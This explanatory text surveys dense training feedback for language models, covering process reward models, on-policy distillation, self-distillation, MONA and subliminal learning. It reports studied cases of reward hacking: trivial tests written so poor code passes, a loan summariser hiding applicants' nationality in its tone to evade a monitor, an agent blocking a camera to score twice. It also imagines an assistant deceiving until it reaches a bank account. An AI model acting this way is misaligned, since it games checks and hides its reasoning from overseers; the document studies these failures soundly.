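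In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used far more labels. OpenAI had people grade 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. The team then trained a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step, and used it to choose the best of many solutions written by a GPT-4-based model. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

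These two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller ones. The large process reward model replaced the human graders and labelled the same solutions either by step or by outcome. The small models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Concentrating the labelling on wrong solutions that an existing reward model scored highly made each label about 2.6 times as useful, because such a solution is certain to contain a step that the reward model scored wrongly.

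Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to score finished solutions, and deliberately did no reinforcement learning with them. Picking the best of a thousand ordinary solutions doesn't test whether a reward model stays accurate when a policy has been trained to maximize its score.

### A judge who repeats a mistake

DeepSeek did try process reward models in reinforcement learning, and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three difficulties:

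- Developers can't easily define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labelling may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy inevitably learns to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found that models that score each step were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It cautioned that its own failure with the approach doesn't prove the approach can't work.

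*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters exploited step scores used as rewards by producing nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps. Padding might raise the reward because the scores are added together. If a scorer gives every plausible step 0.9, ten steps total 9 points and fifteen total 13.5. The researchers addressed this by clipping the rewards and replacing raw scores with differences between them, which keeps the total bounded however many steps the model adds. Lightman and colleagues had instead multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct. Under that rule, ten steps at 0.9 score 0.35 and fifteen score 0.21, so a policy trained on it might learn to skip steps.

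More labels help less when they share their errors. Suppose that the error in each of $n$ step labels has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors in any two labels have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n} \right)$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, twenty labels are only about as good as three independent ones, and no number of labels would be as good as four. The formula also leaves out any constant bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. If a judge always overrates confident wording, an outcome reward would favour that wording once per episode. Step rewards would favour it twenty times and show the model which sentences earned the bonus, so dense feedback from a biased judge teaches the bias more efficiently.

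*VeriGate* (2026) still warns that policies trained directly on process reward models exploit consistent quirks in the scores without reasoning any better. *BioPRM* cites two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, that expose weaknesses in learned step scorers.

Developers can instead check steps with a program. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model builds its solution from operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks every step against these declarations. This check needs no human labels and has no learned judge for the policy to exploit, but it only covers what the declarations specify. A program can confirm that a function received a date and returned a price, but not that charging this price was fair. For agents that use tools, step scores often still depend on outcomes. The same paper notes that the correctness of these agents' actions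 is often not clear-cut, so developers estimate it from how the episode turned out.

### A teacher for every token

The densest evaluative signal in current use comes from a second language model. *Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher. In the older form, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answer and the teacher assesses each token of it. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the score for the token $x_t$, written after the text $c_t$, as

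$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid c_t)$$

The score is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when the teacher assigns it a lower one. It replaces the advantage in the policy gradient, so each token gets its own score.

In the earlier example of the falling stone, the student gave probabilities of 0.5 to "four", 0.3 to "five", 0.15 to "nine" and 0.05 to "blue". If the teacher gives the same words 0.8, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.02, the student scores $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$ for writing "four" and $\log(0.1/0.3) \approx -1.10$ for writing "five". The average score over all four words, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.23. This average can never be positive, and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Its negative is the *reverse KL divergence*, a standard measure of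 how far one distribution is from another.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for an answer splits exactly into one score per token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to compute these scores. The program can compare the models on only the token the student wrote, on the entire vocabulary, or, to save time, on a few of the most likely tokens.

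Unlike a value function, the teacher adds information that the verdicts the student receives don't contain. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with the fixed number of bits per episode in reinforcement learning. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to combining a signal at every token with training on the student's own text, which includes the situations that the student's mistakes lead to.

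Distilling a model this way can take far less processor time than reinforcement learning. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports a mathematics test by Thinking Machines in which a distilled model reached 70% on AIME problems after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. This is the developer's own comparison, and the student already had a capable teacher.

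DeepSeek found a similar advantage with the older form of distillation. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and another by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1. The first solved 47.0% of AIME problems, while the second solved 72.6% and also scored higher on the other three tests. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned much of its skill from outcome rewards. The student learned quickly from dense examples because a much larger model had already gone through the slow process of finding good solutions from sparse rewards. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

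In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers with few checked examples use sparse rewards for models able to explore and discover better behaviour, and dense teacher signals to compress that behaviour into a smaller model.

The teacher's scores are useful only where they are reliable. As *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, the student determines which texts the teacher scores, so developers have to check the teacher on the student's writing and not just on its own. If a derivation has an error in line 3, the teacher may score line 4 highly because it follows from line 3. The scores measure how likely the teacher would have been to write each token, which does not always match how good the token is.

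### Learning from an error message

A model can also act as its own teacher if it receives extra information. Suppose it writes a program that crashes, and the error message shows that line 12 tried to read a tenth item from a list of nine. A verdict would record only that the program failed. In *self-distillation*, the developers instead show the error message to a copy of the model, which reassesses the original program. The copy gives the faulty tokens on line 12 a lower probability than the model did without the message, and the developers use this difference to train the model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) develops a method of this kind.

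Much of the information in an error message is factual, such as the length of the list. Training turns these facts into judgements on individual tokens, so an environment that responds in detail can give an agent dense evaluative feedback without a human grader. For this to work, the informed copy has to interpret the message correctly, and the message has to be relevant to what the developers want. For example, a program that sends customers' data to the wrong company may run without producing any error message.

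*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two faults in existing self-distillation methods. Their training objectives don't guarantee that each update increases the reward, even when the informed copy is better than the student on average. The methods also assess tokens one at a time, so they can miss the delayed effects of an early decision. For instance, choosing the wrong data structure in the first line may look harmless but make the finished program too slow. The paper's alternative, DistIL, accounts for later consequences when assigning credit, and the researchers prove that in theory it improves the policy steadily. They report strong results in scientific reasoning, programming and hard mathematics.

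### Objectives that take the same steps

Process feedback can distinguish between two objectives if they lead to different visible steps. A model that solves a problem and a model that guesses can both give the right answer, but a grader who reads their working can reward just the model that solved it. Uesato and colleagues' results on faulty reasoning show this benefit.

Grading every step can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same steps. In the experiment where the correct option was always A, developers could have required the models to show their working and graded every line. This would have exposed a model that chose A without doing any maths. But a model that calculated the answer properly and then wrote A out of habit would show the same steps on the training questions as a model that calculated the answer and looked for it among the options. Even perfect labels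 on every step would be the same for both, so they would give no information about which of the two the developers had trained. The dense losses on the cheese conversations had the same limitation.

Written steps also don't necessarily reveal the reasoning behind them. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, which matters especially where a model might deceive. An assistant that keeps honest accounts because it cares about honesty could write the same steps for years as one that keeps them only until it gains access to the company's bank account. Grading more of those steps gives a developer more evidence of how both assistants keep accounts, but doesn't show what either would do with access to the bank account.

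Feedback from a teacher model has the same problem. If developers used the original CoinRun agent to train a second agent on levels with scattered coins, the teacher would supply an exact probability for every movement. These dense scores would settle what the student should do, but they would teach it the original agent's mistake of running past the coin to the wall. Distillation can determine a student's behaviour very precisely, but it can't give the student information about what the developers wanted that the teacher lacks.

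### Approval without outcomes

Developers can also change how feedback on a step affects earlier decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, even if each step has its own score. An agent can therefore learn to use one step to set up an undeserved reward at a later one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive with a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. When training adjusts an action, it counts only the reward for that action:

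$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn long plans because the overseer approves of steps that seem likely to help later.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored each test for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the task the tests covered. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, but the code written afterwards earns 0.5 points with thorough tests and 0.95 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.95 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, which is 1 in both cases,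 so it favours neither.

The real models behaved accordingly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, then wrote poor code that passed them. They earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Both kinds of training used the same step scores, so the extra feedback didn't prevent the cheating. MONA prevented it by not counting the code's reward toward the tests.

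In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, then used the tone to decide. The monitor, itself a form of step feedback, detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about as high as a model could reach without using nationality.

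A third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. It did so most consistently when the overseer's foresight was accurate, though fairly inaccurate foresight could also be enough if the agent was trained to look a few steps ahead.

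MONA needs someone to judge whether a step seems sensible before its results are known. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement of each summary with the result a fixed copy of the model got when it decided on the loan. The summariser again learned to convey nationality through its tone. By the data-processing inequality, approval computed from outcomes can't contain a standard that the outcomes lack, and these outcomes rewarded the use of nationality.

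MONA doesn't help with cheating that takes a single step. A model could still write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs, or flatter a user within one reply. The model also has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect, and that developers should choose steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

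An agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that expert commentators first took for a blunder. An overseer who approved only sensible-looking moves would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for today's systems. They developed it for much more capable ones, whose plans people may be unable to check.

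MONA removes a reason for training to create a bad strategy, but it does not determine the agent's objective. In the test-writing example, thorough and trivial tests earn equal rewards, so the model keeps whatever tendency it had before. If it was already disposed to set up later cheating, the approval reward may never penalize that disposition. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might cheat over several steps even though its reinforcement learning never encouraged this.

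### Traits hidden in numbers

When the dense signal comes from another model, it can carry dispositions that nobody chose to teach. Developers can also transfer a disposition deliberately. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, used on-policy distillation to pass a teacher's habit of reasoning briefly to a student. The student received no reward for the task itself and performed about as well as before.

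A stranger case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. After training, the student is more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

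The student has to start from the same base model as the teacher, at least when the data consist of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models failed. One proposed explanation is that tokens become entangled inside a network, so that making one number more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Two copies of the same model would share these accidental links, but a different model would not. Another study found that the transfer depends on the few numbers where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and that it disappears when those numbers are excluded from the loss.

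Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. They trained students with LoRA at different ranks. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the chance that a Qwen student's answer mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% without training to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's standard instructions before each conversation, and without them it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1.

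Full-parameter distillation may therefore be safe from this effect. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Developers who test only for the teacher's trait could also miss some of the transfer, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up related traits instead.

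With ordinary text, a trait may pass from teacher to student even if they don't share a base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language data carried a trait between models with different architectures. Most distillation uses natural language, so a developer who reads every training example and finds nothing wrong would still need to know what the teacher was like.
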